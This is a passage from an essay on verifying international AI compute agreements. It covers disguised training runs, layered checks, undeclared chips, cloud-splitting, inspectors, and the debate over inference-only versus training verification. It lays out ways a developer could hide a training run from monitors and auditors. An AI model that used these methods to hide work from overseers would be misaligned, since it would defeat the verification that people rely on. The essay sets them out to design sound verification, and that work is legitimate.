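The disguise that slowed training most in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment cut its speed by 69.3 per cent. At that speed, a 29-day run on the whole site would take about 3.3 times as long, or 95 days. Inspectors who visited every three months could miss the shorter run but would arrive at least once during the longer one. Sensors would also have about 3.3 times as many chances to detect the run.

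More monitoring time helps only if each window has some chance of exposing the run, which wasn't true of most runs that escaped the simulated data-centre meter. To catch runs disguised like that, a verifier would need a different kind of check, such as repeating the declared jobs to see whether the chips had produced as much as the company said.

The extra cost of the disguise might deter a company, but a government could easily pay it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. The disguise would add $32 million, for a total of about $46 million, and the chips would also bring in less revenue from customers.

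A verifier also shouldn't base its plans on the largest loss. The same disguise caused a 33.8 per cent loss on another model, which would extend 29 days to only 44. The loss on a large cluster could be higher or lower.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues use "layer" for a set of similar methods that together could test all four claims. Their six layers are meant to be largely independent, so that one can still work when another fails.

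Three of the six layers are technical. Security features on the chips would record what ran and sign the record. Network taps would copy a sample of the data moving between chips, so that the verifier could check it against the declared work. External sensors would work alongside a trusted cluster that repeats declared jobs. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

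Network taps would be a useful addition at this site because custom kernels can't remove all the communication that a large training run needs. But the verifier could read the data only if the company left it unencrypted or shared the key. Covering every link between chips would also require vendors to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss traffic inside each server.

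Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement to the six layers because distinguishing training from inference is too coarse for most rules, especially as developers use more inference to make training data. They also expect that evaders could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them, whereas a whistleblower programme could start with little preparation.

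Some checks can fail together. For example, code that disguises a chip's activity by smoothing its power use could weaken both a current probe and the building's power meter, but it wouldn't stop the engineer who wrote it from reporting it. A verifier with money for two checks should therefore usually choose two with different weaknesses over two sensors that measure nearly the same thing.

### Chips and sites that nobody declared

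No check on the 10,000 known chips can find a second data centre. Lifland argues that a company can get around nearly every rule that limits the resources for AI development by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. This is hard to prevent because, in a country with a million AI chips, even an inventory that was 99 per cent complete would miss 10,000, as many as the whole declared site has.

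The most direct remedy is to track chips from the factory to their destruction. The verifier would inspect a random sample to confirm that those chips were where their owners claimed. The main difficulty is existing chips, which inspectors would have to trace after the fact. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can help find large buildings that use a lot of power, and suppliers' records can show who bought cooling and electrical equipment. But a developer could hide a data centre underground or inside another kind of facility, or spread the chips over many small sites.

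A developer could create a similar gap without a secret building by splitting work between cloud providers. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP divided equally among ten providers would take about 700,000 chip-hours at each, or 325 chips for 90 days. Each provider might have accurate records and see nothing unusual. To detect the run, someone would have to combine the records and recognise that the ten customers were the same developer, which is difficult if they use different company names. Providers could look for related payments, shared staff or regular exchanges of data with another cloud, though honest customers use several clouds too.

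Splitting a training run slows it because the parts must exchange updates over slower connections, but newer training methods reduce the slowdown. Providers in a country outside the agreement may also refuse to share their records.

Dean and Larsen count work on outside compute among the most worrying loopholes in a company audit, partly because it can grow without anyone intending to deceive the auditor. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company does no such work. A regulator could then at least punish a specific false statement.

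### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors can notice things that no sensor at the declared site would measure. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI laboratories. They would have read-only access to logs and telemetry, question employees and examine the equipment. According to the article, this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

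That seems too confident about the digital records. The logs and telemetry at this site pass through hosts that the company controls, so inspectors with read-only access could be reading false records. Their physical presence is more valuable because they can count chips, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, check seals, and ask why a team that supposedly only serves models employs specialists in model training.

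Employees know more than visitors do. Baker and colleagues report that the published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. They suggest requiring all relevant staff to visit an office that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Each employee could also check the company's declarations about their own work, which would help even those unaware of the whole scheme spot a false statement.

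A secret is much more likely to come out when many people know it. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 per cent with 100 people and 10 per cent with ten. A company would also choose people it expected to stay quiet, so the real chances could be lower. Rewards can raise them, and the American securities regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

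Automation threatens this layer, because AI agents can now write code that once required human engineers, each of whom was a possible witness. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to train these agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheater would first have to remove that behaviour, which might involve another person who could report the violation. Technicians, builders and suppliers would still be possible witnesses to an undeclared site.

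### Stop training first, or let some continue

The imagined site has promised to do no training. Researchers disagree about how far international agreements should rely on such promises. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Inference-only verification would confirm that monitored chips run only permitted models, which could support a coordinated pause on training. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

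The best argument for starting with inference is that it is simpler to check. If a treaty bans training on monitored chips, any training is a violation, so inspectors don't need to calculate how much took place or rely on poor estimates of FLOP from power readings. The permitted models also stay fixed, unlike a model in training, so the verifier can keep a list of their hashes and rerun small samples of their work. A comment under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends starting with inference and examining models after they are finished until training checks are ready.

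It would also be less drastic than a shutdown. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably require governments to close data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Inference checks would let the data centres reopen to serve customers.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a few measures could block training even before the full system is ready. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. If a server could send out only 10 megabytes a second, a new set of a trillion one-byte weights would take about 28 hours to leave, so a wipe would erase it first. Another is to rerun enough of the site's work to keep hidden output below 0.01 per cent. The article estimates that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked around such limits,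 which would give governments time to build something better.

That estimate excludes rapid research by AI systems, which is a large exception at the end of 2026. The author also knows of no prototype that meets the required limits. So inference checks are closer to use than training checks, but neither is ready.

Lui argues only that it would be a mistake to stake most technical and political effort on inference checks, not that the checks are useless. A pause on training could stop developers from updating medical models or fixing dangerous behaviour, as well as from building more capable systems. Governments that find these drawbacks too serious might still accept a cap, but only if someone has built a way to verify it. If nearly all the research money goes to inference checks, negotiators may later have to choose between a complete ban and no agreement.

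There is also a technical reason to work on both. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord distinguishes inference that serves outside users from inference that is part of training inside the laboratory. Every job at the imagined site could pass a recomputation check even if its outputs were used to train a model elsewhere. An inference-only rule therefore has to control where the outputs go, which requires some of the same record-keeping as a limit on training.

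The case for deploying inference checks before training checks is stronger, because verifiers can already repeat inference but have no tested method for checking a frontier training run. That isn't a reason to delay research on training checks, which will probably take longer to develop. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, also starts with inference and adds verified training later, so the disagreement is largely about how to divide effort now.

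### A domestic audit and a treaty between rivals

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) warns that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards check that civilian nuclear material inside a state hasn't been diverted to weapons. Arms-control verification lets states check one another's promises about the weapons themselves. The difference matters at the imagined site because a company that cheats its own government has fewer powers than one whose government helps it cheat.

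In a domestic audit, the regulator can demand records, question staff under threat of prosecution and get information from the chip vendor and electricity supplier. This makes a job log more useful than the table indicates, even though the company could alter it. Executives who sign a false disclosure risk penalties, and they can't easily make every supplier's records match it. A sensible first version of the audit would combine the log with a chip count, rerun a sample of jobs and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could add probes to every chip later, if that evidence gave them a reason to look more closely.

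In a treaty between rivals, the inspected government might control the vendor, the cloud provider and the police. Domestic penalties would do little to deter a violation that the government itself had ordered. The verifier would need sensors and trusted machines that the inspected state couldn't secretly alter. The inspected state, in turn, would fear that foreign equipment might steal secrets or sabotage the site. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, open designs, take apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions, and strictly limit what information can leave. An international body might seem more neutral than a rival's inspectors, but it would lack the intelligence services of a major state.

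A treaty may also cover more than the amount of training. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) includes safety tests, evaluation results and the uses of a model among the claims that states might want to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need major new infrastructure.

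The United States could regulate its own companies first. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. An audit in the United States could test the equipment and show how often honest work raises alarms, but it wouldn't show whether the same checks could withstand a hostile government.

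Panda considers politics the main obstacle to nuclear verification, though technology has limited it too. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections a complete nuclear test ban should allow each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Later that year they agreed to a narrower ban that left out underground tests. If every alarm required a visit, a data centre with 1,100 alarms an hour would use up either quota almost immediately. An AI treaty would have to let inspectors resolve most alarms without a special visit, for example by repeating jobs on a trusted machine, and reserve visits for the few that remained unexplained.
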